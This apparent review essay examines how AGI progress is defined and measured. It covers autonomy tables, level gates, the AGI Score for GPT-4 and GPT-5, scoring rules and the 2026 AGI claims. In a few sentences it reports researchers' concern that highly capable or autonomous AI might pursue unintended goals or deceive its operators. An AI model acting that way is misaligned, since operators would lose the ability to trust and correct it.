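| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability probably needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | a person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
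| 1. Tool | a person keeps full control and automates small sub-tasks | checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | a person and AI coordinate as equals | training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | research on protein folding | Expert AGI |
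| 5. Agent | AI acts fully autonomously | a personal assistant that works alone | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

More autonomy isn't always better. For example, driving tests will still require ordinary cars even if cars that can drive themselves anywhere become common. The risks also change as autonomy increases. Morris and colleagues associate tools with loss of skill, collaborators with emotional attachment to AI, and fully autonomous agents with concentration of power and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its users did not intend.

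AI systems have since done long autonomous jobs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a run in which AI autonomously found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Morris and colleagues had expected full autonomy to require Exceptional AGI or ASI, but they had also written that an uneven system might justify more autonomy in the areas where it is strongest. That exception matters because someone deciding whether to let a system fix software unsupervised needs to know how well it fixes software, and its general level is not much help.

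### Other ways to separate the levels

OpenAI's scale is based on the kind of work AI can do. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its employees five stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which can solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents, which can take actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
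5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

Executives told staff that OpenAI was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. Two months later Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that its o1 model had reached stage 2.

These stages are easy to remember, and it is roughly clear why a company would want each one. But they have no published thresholds for completion, and it isn't obvious that they must come in this order. Genewein and colleagues list faster methods for multiplying matrices and improvements to chip circuits among AI's recent achievements, and these sound like the work of an innovator. The scale doesn't specify how reliably an agent has to act, so it is unclear whether AI had already finished the agent stage by then.

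The survey *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) defines three levels, separated largely by how much the system still needs people. At level 1, "Embryonic" AGI, a system usually matches or beats people on particular benchmarks. The authors placed the leading systems of the time at this level. At level 2, a system can replace people in many tasks, but people still have to help create it. At level 3, "Ultimate" AGI, a system develops itself without human intervention, even when its goal is vague. The authors concede that these definitions may be high-level and abstract.

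**Level gates** are a more formal alternative. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) sorts collections of tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use. A system's score for a family is its worst result on any collection in that family. To reach a level, the system must meet that level's threshold in every family, and keep meeting it when testers vary the tests and their surroundings in controlled ways.

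For example, suppose a system scores 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6 on three collections of reasoning tests, and the threshold for reasoning is 0.7. Its reasoning score is the lowest of the three, 0.6, so it doesn't reach the level, however good its memory is. This rule also removes one way to inflate a rating, because adding easy tests to a family cannot raise the worst result. Adding hard tests can only lower the rating or leave it unchanged.

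Chojecki's levels of autonomous AI (AAI) run from AAI-0 to AAI-4, or "Full AGI". The companion paper, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), gives default thresholds for them. At AAI-1 a system can use at least three tools and succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time under slightly changed conditions. At AAI-2 it keeps improving itself for at least seven consecutive days in one domain, and people can inspect the changes. At AAI-3, or "Baby AGI", it must improve at a set rate in several domains, score at least 0.7 for planning, and remember a project for at least 30 days.

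The two papers, both from late 2025, describe AAI-2 differently, so the gates are less settled than their numerical thresholds make them look. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, AAI-2 is a broadly capable assistant with moderate autonomy and a short memory, while in the companion paper it is a system that improves itself. A broadly capable assistant that never improves itself could meet the first description but not the second. Users in different fields may also tighten the default thresholds over time, so the same label could mean different things in medicine and in software, or in 2026 and 2030. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* contains no new data, so it does not test whether the gates usefully separate real systems.

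A third approach is to avoid an overall level. In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators. These are nine separate scales:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

Each scale has five levels, which experts describe in words, and level 5 represents full human ability. The experts rated the AI of late 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 for the rest. AI has advanced so quickly that these ratings are now a poor guide to what it can do. The separate scales are still useful because a policymaker interested in care robots can look at manipulation and social interaction without deciding how much they should count towards general intelligence.

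Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2021) adapted NASA's nine readiness levels to AI in *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels*. NASA rates one technology in one use, but "speech recognition" might mean recognising ten commands in a quiet car or following any conversation in a crowded bar. They therefore rated each technology at several degrees of generality and plotted the results as a curve. Readiness tends to fall as generality rises, because a company can sell a narrow version of a product while researchers are still developing a broad one.

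This seems to me the clearest answer to "how ready is AI?", because it shows that the answer depends on the range of uses. It is less helpful for deciding whether AGI exists, because AGI lies at the general end of the curve, where someone still has to choose the tasks.

### From AGI to superintelligence

A scale that ends with "better than all humans" puts every superhuman system on the same level. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, extended the scale upwards. They start from Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence, which the Knoxville group had considered for its roadmap. Intelligence is a continuum on this measure, so they think they can discuss the route from AGI to ASI without fixing exact thresholds.

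One way to divide progress is to mark three points on a continuum of intelligence. AGI is roughly as intelligent as a single person, and ASI exceeds what large groups of experts can do in virtually all areas of human activity. Universal AI, at the far end, is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run it exactly, but increasingly powerful systems could approximate it.

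The point marked AGI is ambiguous because Genewein and colleagues describe it in two ways. They equate it with Competent AGI, which is set at the median performance of *skilled* adults, but they also describe it as roughly the median performance of today's humans. The skilled median is a far higher standard for a task like translating Japanese.

ASI is defined as a system that reliably outperforms a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, using only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years of work. ASI should also finish faster than the group, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

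The 2010 limit keeps the human standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and in the extreme case they could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI once adding a large group of people no longer improved its performance. They decided against this partly because it might set the bar much higher. It would also encourage people to overlook the human work still needed to direct such a system towards results people find worthwhile.

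Fixing the date solves the problem of the moving standard, but nobody could run the comparison, because a judge would have to estimate what 20,000 experts would have achieved with old computers. An estimate is probably good enough for discussing possible futures, which is what Genewein and colleagues wanted, but it would be hard to use in a law. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes the period beyond AGI as becoming a matter for empirical research and governance, and both would need something easier to measure.

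The two points are also far apart. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. On the original grid, Expert AGI, Exceptional AGI and a system that beats every individual person would all fall between those two points. They draw no finer distinctions because their purposes didn't require any.

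Legg also used a coarser scale in an interview, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including composing symphonies and developing new scientific theories, and ASI comes after that. Separating minimal from full AGI let Legg forecast the time between them, which he expected to be three to six years.

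### What is wrong with stages

People have made similar complaints about maturity models in many fields, including that the models assume a single path. The software model's developers gave practical reasons for the order of its levels, but the order of OpenAI's stages has no comparable justification.

Levels of AGI is less open to this objection. On any one task, a system must outperform half of skilled adults before it can outperform 90% of them, but the scale doesn't specify which tasks improve first. Morris and colleagues note that this order could matter a great deal for safety, and that progress between levels may not be steady.

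A more serious complaint is that the stages aren't based on evidence. The general column of the grid had no examples above level 1 in 2023, so nobody could study how Competent AGIs differed from Expert AGIs. Burnell and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, describe the levels as a first step. They warn that when ideas about progress lack strong evidence, researchers struggle to explain how far AI has come and governments struggle to write effective rules.

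This matters most when people use levels to predict effects. Morris and colleagues associated Expert AGI with job losses, and the two highest levels with AI that might deceive its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal. They expected the risks at lower levels to come more from what people do with AI. In 2026 the group that studied jaggedness argued that an uneven system with strengths in the right places might replace workers in some sectors before it reached Expert level, or transform society well before AGI. A government that waited for either label might therefore act too late.

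The steps are also unequal, although the numbers 1 to 5 make them look even. Going from Emerging to Competent changes the comparison group from unskilled people to skilled ones. After that, if a skill follows a bell curve, the step from the 50th to the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations, and from the 90th to the 99th about 1.0. The size of the last step depends on how many people have the skill. The best of a thousand people will typically be about 0.9 standard deviations above the 99th percentile, and the best of a million about 2.5.

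The upper levels hardly make sense for some tasks. Any careful adult can avoid losing at noughts and crosses, so no machine can outperform 99 per cent of skilled players. A benchmark with many such tasks would keep a system out of the higher levels for no good reason, unless testers counted ties in its favour.

A label can also become a target. Customers used the software model's levels to choose contractors, which gave firms a reason to care about the rating itself. AI companies have similar reasons, since claiming to have reached AGI brings attention and may affect their contracts. Chojecki's scale requires testers to publish one of the main thresholds before an audit begins. This prevents them from changing it after they see the results, but developers also learn exactly what they have to beat.

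Defenders of levels can accept much of this. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* denies that there is a single "human level", because people differ and AI will be far above them in some respects and far below in others. It still argues that names for levels are convenient, even if reductive, because they correspond to important thresholds in AI's effects on society. Morris and colleagues also reasonably argue that a path with several stages draws attention to risks that arise before AGI, which policymakers might neglect if they were given only a single endpoint.

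I think this is a good defence of levels as a vocabulary, provided that people say which scale they are using. Legg uses "full AGI" to cover the whole range of human cognition, Keep the Future Human uses it to mean superhuman general-purpose AI, and Chojecki uses it for a system that can sustain its own upkeep and expansion. A law that took effect when a company reached "full AGI" would have a quite different trigger under each definition.

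Morris and colleagues also suggested that the documentation for each leading model should show its mixture of levels alongside the overall label, so that a user could see, for example, that a model was Competent at essays but only Emerging at mathematics.

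## How a map is turned into a score or a profile

Turning a map into one number means deciding how to test each entry, how many points it is worth, and how to combine the points. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) published their decisions in detail in *A Definition of AGI*, so their AGI Score is a good example to examine. The group includes McGrew, the test author who works on CHC theory, and Gary Marcus, who proposed the kitchen test. They define AGI as an AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and a system that meets this definition scores 100 per cent.

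### Ten domains worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten domains on the broad abilities of CHC theory. They left out physical skills. Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. All ten domains have equal weight. In people, tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems strongly predict performance on other mental tests, which might justify giving reasoning extra weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not assume that this holds for machines.

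Many of the tests come from exams and psychological test batteries:

- For science, a system needs the top mark in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take. One subject earns 1 point and two earn the full 2. History and social science work the same way.
- For induction, it solves Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows a hidden rule and one shape is missing. The group keeps two private sets, each in pictures and in words. For each format, a result below the human median earns nothing, one from the 50th percentile up to the 90th earns 1 point, and anything higher earns 2.
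- For adaptation, it sorts cards by a rule that nobody states. It learns only whether each choice was right, and the rule changes without warning. Fewer than 15 errors earns the single point.
- For long-term memory storage, it learns the names that go with several faces, and must recall them in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another test, a user asks it always to use the Oxford comma, and testers check a week's worth of experiences later whether it still does so without a reminder.

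Other entries use existing AI benchmarks, such as a set of school arithmetic problems of which a system must solve more than 95 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a pass on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They describe their scheme as a collection of tasks that anyone can grade by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This should help the scheme outlast any one benchmark, but two graders can reach different totals, so a difference of a few points between systems may mean little.

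The thresholds also make the scale uneven. A system that improves from the 50th to the 89th percentile on Raven's matrices gains no points, then gains a full point when it reaches the 90th.

For a person, a perfect score requires top marks in at least six Advanced Placement exams, a result in the top tenth on Raven's matrices, competition-level algebra and geometry, and full marks for musical judgement and reaction time. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the test, and that a college degree would not be enough. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without knowing what a typical graduate would score, nobody can tell how far a system with 57 points falls short of that level.

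### The results for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | none |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | none |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | sounds, most images, half of the tests that combine senses |
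| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | making things up, some fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | visual reasoning, scanning, half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | speech sounds, rhythm, music, some voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The total rose by 30 points, from 27 to 57. Ten of those points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not handle images or sound. Two more came from working-memory tests that use images or several senses. So at least 12 points reflect new kinds of input and output, and up to 18 reflect better knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and use of language. Both kinds of progress are real, but a reader who saw only the totals might think the model had become twice as clever.

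Three domains did not improve at all. Speed depends partly on a system's hardware, so a faster data centre might add some of the missing 7 points without any change to the model. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties for this reason, though they want testers to measure it everywhere.

Memory storage is the most important gap. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to amnesia, since the system has to relearn the context in every interaction. Developers work around it by giving the model a very long text to read at the start, such as all the code in a project, but the group expects this to fail on work that builds up context over days or weeks. They call the workaround a "capability contortion", meaning the use of one strength to cover for a weakness. They also apply the term to searching for facts that the model cannot reliably recall. Such workarounds can make a system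 look more general than it is.

Some of the sample questions are weak. In one working-memory task, the system watches a film of up to three hours and answers questions about it, such as who takes the credit for levitating Nessarose in *Wicked*. A model trained on enough text about the film could answer without watching it. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this problem. They advise graders to rephrase questions or write similar ones, and warn that solving their examples is not the same as solving the task. This is good advice, but it leaves much of the work to the grader.

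The essay *A bad definition of AGI* objects that models lack something that most people have but that is hard to define. In its example, a model made a change its user had requested. When asked afterward whether the change was a good idea, the model replied that it absolutely was not. A sensible person would have said so before making the change. None of the ten domains obviously covers this failure. Someone could add an entry for it, but part of the essay's objection is that nobody knows exactly what that entry should be.

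Nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for the leading models of 2026. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the score still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. They had written in October 2025 that a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year. That was probably right, but confirming it would require scores for the newer models.

### One profile, several totals

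Suppose a system has full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth. Its average is 90 per cent and its minimum is zero. The geometric and harmonic means lie between these two rules. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, while the harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, and testers treat the harmonic mean as zero too. The table shows how the results change as the tenth score rises.

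| Score in the tenth domain | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 50 |

The average hardly changes, because high scores in other domains offset the low one. The minimum depends only on the weakest domain, so a team could double its system's scores in the other nine without changing it. The geometric mean is zero if any domain scores zero, but other low scores reduce it surprisingly little. It rises from 0 to 63 if the system earns 1 per cent in the missing domain, which might depend on how generously somebody marked one answer.

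Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to show a weakness in their own total score. They warn that a system that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the average. Fourati argues that real generality requires enough competence in every essential domain, because human abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. The proposed measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

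score = (average of each domain score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and for very large negative values it approaches the minimum. Fourati calculates the score for every *p* between −1 and 1 and averages the results. The invented system with nine full domains gets about 38 per cent by this method. GPT-5 gets 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7. (Fourati starts from an average of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.)

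This penalises imbalance, but it also requires new choices. A zero would break the calculation for negative values of *p*, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. With that replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 per cent; with a true zero it would be 0. If the replacement were 1 per cent of full marks, the same profile would score about 39 per cent, and nobody can measure a model's memory finely enough to say which figure is right.

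The boundaries between domains also affect the score. Hendrycks and colleagues separate storing memories from retrieving them, while Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one faculty. If Hendrycks and colleagues merged their two memory domains, GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20 on memory, or 20 per cent. With nine equally weighted domains, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54, even though the model would still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation.

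Splitting domains has the opposite effect. When Fourati applied geometric means to the narrower abilities inside each domain, GPT-5's auditory score fell from 60 to nearly 0 because it scored zero on rhythm, music and speech sounds. Its reasoning score fell from 70 to 19, or to 5 if every narrow ability counted equally. Fourati takes this as evidence that even 24 per cent is too high. It is at least as good evidence that a strict rule lowers a system's score when the map is divided more finely.

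Fourati also argues that the lower figures, 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4, agree better with difficult independent tests. A version of GPT-5 scored about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a later edition of Chollet's puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. But the designers of a test choose how hard to make it, so easier puzzles might have matched the ordinary average just as well.

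No single scoring rule suits every purpose. Morris, Altman and colleagues pictured an uneven system as a floor of capability with spikes and valleys. Someone worried about misuse needs to know the highest spike, and an employer who wants to hand over a whole job needs to know the deepest valley in that job, but an average shows neither.

### Why strict rules get harsher as the list grows

Suppose a system must pass every entry and has a 99 per cent chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, its chance of passing the whole list is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of entries.

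| Entries on the list | Chance of passing all of them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 440 | 1% |

The last row shows the result of splitting each of the 110 lowest entries in DeepMind's taxonomy into four, which would not change what the system can do. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing every entry on a list of 100, a system would need to pass each one about 99.9 per cent of the time.

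Real test results are correlated. A system that fails to understand spoken instructions will fail many auditory tests together, so the chance of passing every test is higher than these figures. In the extreme case, where one fault causes every failure, the chance stays at 99 per cent however long the list becomes. The true chance lies between these figures and 99 per cent, and testers would need data on how failures cluster in that kind of system to find it.

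If a system must pass every entry, a longer list makes it more likely that every system will fail. Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but a longer list makes serious gaps harder to see in the average. With 100 equally weighted entries, complete failure on one lowers the score by only 1 point, even if the failure is an inability to remember anything.

### A profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues chose not to publish a total score. In their protocol, testers first run the system on a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty and draw the ten results as a profile.

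They want the tasks to be held out, meaning that developers never see them, and they want an independent third party to check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people, since some that people find easy are hard for AI. The tasks should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format, such as multiple choice, can raise or lower a result for reasons unrelated to the faculty being tested.

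Each of the ten figures still combines many results. Perception has 39 entries below it, which must be reduced to one percentile. Burnell and colleagues mention simply adding up the results or using item response theory, but leave the choice open. Item response theory is a set of statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Under a simple average, a system with superb hearing and poor sight could land in the middle of the perception scale, and the profile would not show the difference between the two.

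They give three sources of uncertainty. The tasks may be poor or too similar to one another. They may fail to isolate the faculty being tested, which is the problem of construct validity. The same system may also give different answers to the same task. For example, if a job has ten steps and a system gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it will finish the job correctly in about 60 per cent of attempts. The system will almost always pass if the tester allows five attempts and counts any success, but only about 8 per cent of the time if the tester requires five successes in a row.

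Scoring above the human median on all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being as able as a typical person. Burnell and colleagues include a system with these scores among the profiles they describe, and say it would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, which is quite strong, one person in eleven would be.

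Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty. They considered requiring it to match the best person in the sample, but found that maximum too uncertain. In a sample of 1,000 adults, ten people are above the 99th percentile, while the maximum depends on one person, who may have performed unusually well that day.

Another difficulty is deciding what to test. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole product, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use and its parts may be impossible to separate. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around it. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for their memory tests. A product that saves notes to a file might therefore do well on the first scheme's memory test and score zero on the second's.

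Neither a score nor a profile shows how much a model costs to run. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Chollet said that running OpenAI's o3 model on his puzzles cost about $30 per task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A percentile for reasoning would be more useful to potential users if the price were listed beside it.

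### The Kaggle competition

DeepMind did not yet have the tests that its protocol requires. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to compete for $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 each for the top two entries for each faculty and $25,000 each for the four best overall.

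*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), a competition entry, describes a test of planning in which a model has to assign employees to shifts while obeying a set of constraints. Ordinary optimisation software can calculate the best possible schedule, so the test can score the model's schedule against it from 0 to 100. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 shift slots, and a program generates new ones on demand, which makes it hard for developers to train on the answers.

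| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 99 | 54 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 85 | 31 | 71 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 74 | 39 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 54 | 48 | 63 |
| All models tested | 82 | 58 | 29 | not given |

Newer models have since overtaken these, but the results still show how much a score can depend on the size of the schedules tested. The average score of all the models was 82 per cent on small schedules and 29 per cent on large ones, so the tester could have reported almost any figure between them by choosing the size. Size also affects the ranking: GPT-5.4 came second overall but was last of these four on the large schedules, while Claude Opus 4.6 moved from fourth to second. The top of the scale is the best possible schedule, so a score of 54 doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

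The competition produced usable tests, but its results were disputed. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the winner of a prize for executive functions, discusses designing games as tests. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that the results came out on 1 June and that a grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports an angry discussion on the forum Hacker News, where commenters said that AI had obviously written another winning entry. The article is an opinion piece that uses the story to promote certain software tools, and the commenters' impression is weak evidence of who wrote the entry. Even if they were right, the test could still be good, and the human sample and independent check that DeepMind's protocol calls for would settle whether it is.

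### Does a percentage measure distance?

People naturally read 57 per cent as "a little over halfway". In 2012, the Knoxville group (Adams and colleagues) encouraged a similar reading of their own map. They suggested that good results in 25 per cent of their competency areas, in several scenarios, would be interesting progress toward AGI, that 50 per cent would be very substantial progress, and that at 90 per cent a team could claim to be "almost there". They called this a qualitative assessment and wrote that there was no obvious way to build a precise measure from their lists, but they thought the rule was better than nothing.

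It is hard to apply even as a rough guide, because it doesn't specify how good a result must be. GPT-5 scored full marks in two of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, at least 90 per cent in three, and at least half marks in five. Its progress was very substantial if "good" means half marks, but not yet interesting if "good" means full marks.

A deeper problem is that abilities may be useful only in combination. Goertzel, who helped write the 2012 rule, and Wigmore argued in 2011 that a mind with six of its ten necessary components might hardly work at all. A simple model shows how this would affect a percentage score. In the model, a mind has ten components, each job needs some of them, and every combination is equally common. The table gives the share of jobs that a system can do.

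| Components in place | Jobs needing 1 component | Jobs needing 2 | Jobs needing 5 | Jobs needing all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 22% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If each job needs one component, the percentage of components a system has is also the percentage of jobs it can do, and the 2012 rule works well. But if each job needs five, a system with half the components can do almost none of the jobs, and adding the last component doubles the number it can do. A map's average could therefore rise steadily for years while the system remained of little use, and then the system's usefulness could jump.

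GPT-5 is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. It scored zero for memory storage but earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so those abilities evidently did not depend on storing memories. The argument is more convincing for long projects, where a worker has to plan, notice mistakes and remember what happened last week. Fourati's imaginary successor to GPT-5 shows how much the choice between these views matters. Its only difference is a score of 30 per cent for memory storage, which adds 3 points to the ordinary average but raises the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

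A high percentage can also overstate how close a system is to the goal. Adams and colleagues quoted a warning from Laird and Wray that a design which meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the rest without losing the ones it already meets. Two systems could both score 90 per cent, even though one needs an extra module to meet the remaining requirements and the other needs a new design.

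The remaining entries may also be the hardest, because developers tend to make progress first where methods and data are already good. GPT-5 was missing 43 points, 23 of them in storage, retrieval and speed, the three domains where it had not improved on GPT-4. Progress on the other 20 points might be quick without indicating anything about progress on those 23. Progress won't necessarily slow down, though, because a new method could solve several hard entries at once.

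### From a percentage to a date

Any projected date for reaching 100 per cent depends on which curve is drawn through the two scores, and any number of curves fit. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If the score keeps gaining about 12 points a year, it reaches 100 in early 2029. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, it gets there in mid-2027. If the gap to 100 instead shrinks by the same proportion every 29 months, the score passes 99 per cent only in about 2042. The storage score was 0 for both models, so it gives no date.

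More data points would help, but only if the same tests, graders, tools and number of attempts produced them all. Otherwise a rise in the score might come from a more lenient grader or a better harness. The testers would also have to keep the list unchanged for the period of the forecast. If they add entries whenever systems do well, the score will lag behind progress. But developers may train for a public list if it stays the same for too long.

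The points would then need a common unit. A forecaster could estimate how long the remaining entries would take from how long past systems took to go from a first partial success to full marks on each entry. This would give memory storage far more weight than the last point for culture. The estimate would still be a guess for any entry that no system had started on, which is where it matters most.

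The rule for combining results also needs evidence. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks. Researchers could test many systems with different profiles on the same real jobs and see whether the average, the minimum or some other combination of scores best predicts which systems succeed. If no combination predicts success well, neither the combined score nor its trend has a clear meaning.

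Finally, somebody would have to use the score to make forecasts and check them. They could start with a modest forecast, such as using this year's profile to predict which jobs next year's systems will be able to do. If the score repeatedly passed such tests, it could support a range of dates.

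## What the maps said when AGI was claimed in 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, announced on X that AGI had arrived. Neither man named any of the many roadmaps, scales and scores that already existed for checking such a claim.

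### The two claims

Brockman was fairly cautious. According to a report of the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but said "it hasn't played out like that at all". He expected that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, a claim that is hard to refute because it covers three models,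 one of them unreleased.

Huang was blunter. His post added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had also declared AGI in March, when he suggested that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, which doesn't make them wrong but is a good reason to want a test that somebody else can apply.

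A year earlier, a claim of AGI would have had legal consequences. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) describes the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in October 2025, which required an independent panel of experts to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's payment of a share of its revenue to Microsoft and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. In April 2026 the companies replaced these conditions with fixed dates, so Brockman's remarks about the AGI era four months later did not require a panel's review.

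### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which publishes a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that neither statement gave a definition, test or threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Some of the evidence came from Astra itself, and some from earlier GPT models.

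| Test | What it involves | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | using a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Agents' Last Exam | tasks for AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | work at a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | hard academic questions, with tools | 57.2% |
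| Imitation Game (Turing test) | conversation like a person's | earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | making something its designers cannot explain from its design | earlier GPT models only |

The Lovelace Test shows how a proposed test can stop being useful. Its inventors had in mind hand-written programs, whose designers can usually trace an output back to a rule. Nobody can do that for most of what a large neural network produces, so a language model might pass without being especially creative.

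The comparison also covers older proposals, including the coffee test, the robot student and Nilsson's employment test. The AGI Society wrote that researchers had evaluated Astra on reasoning, computer use, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of these areas requires a body. The society also wrote that researchers had not evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

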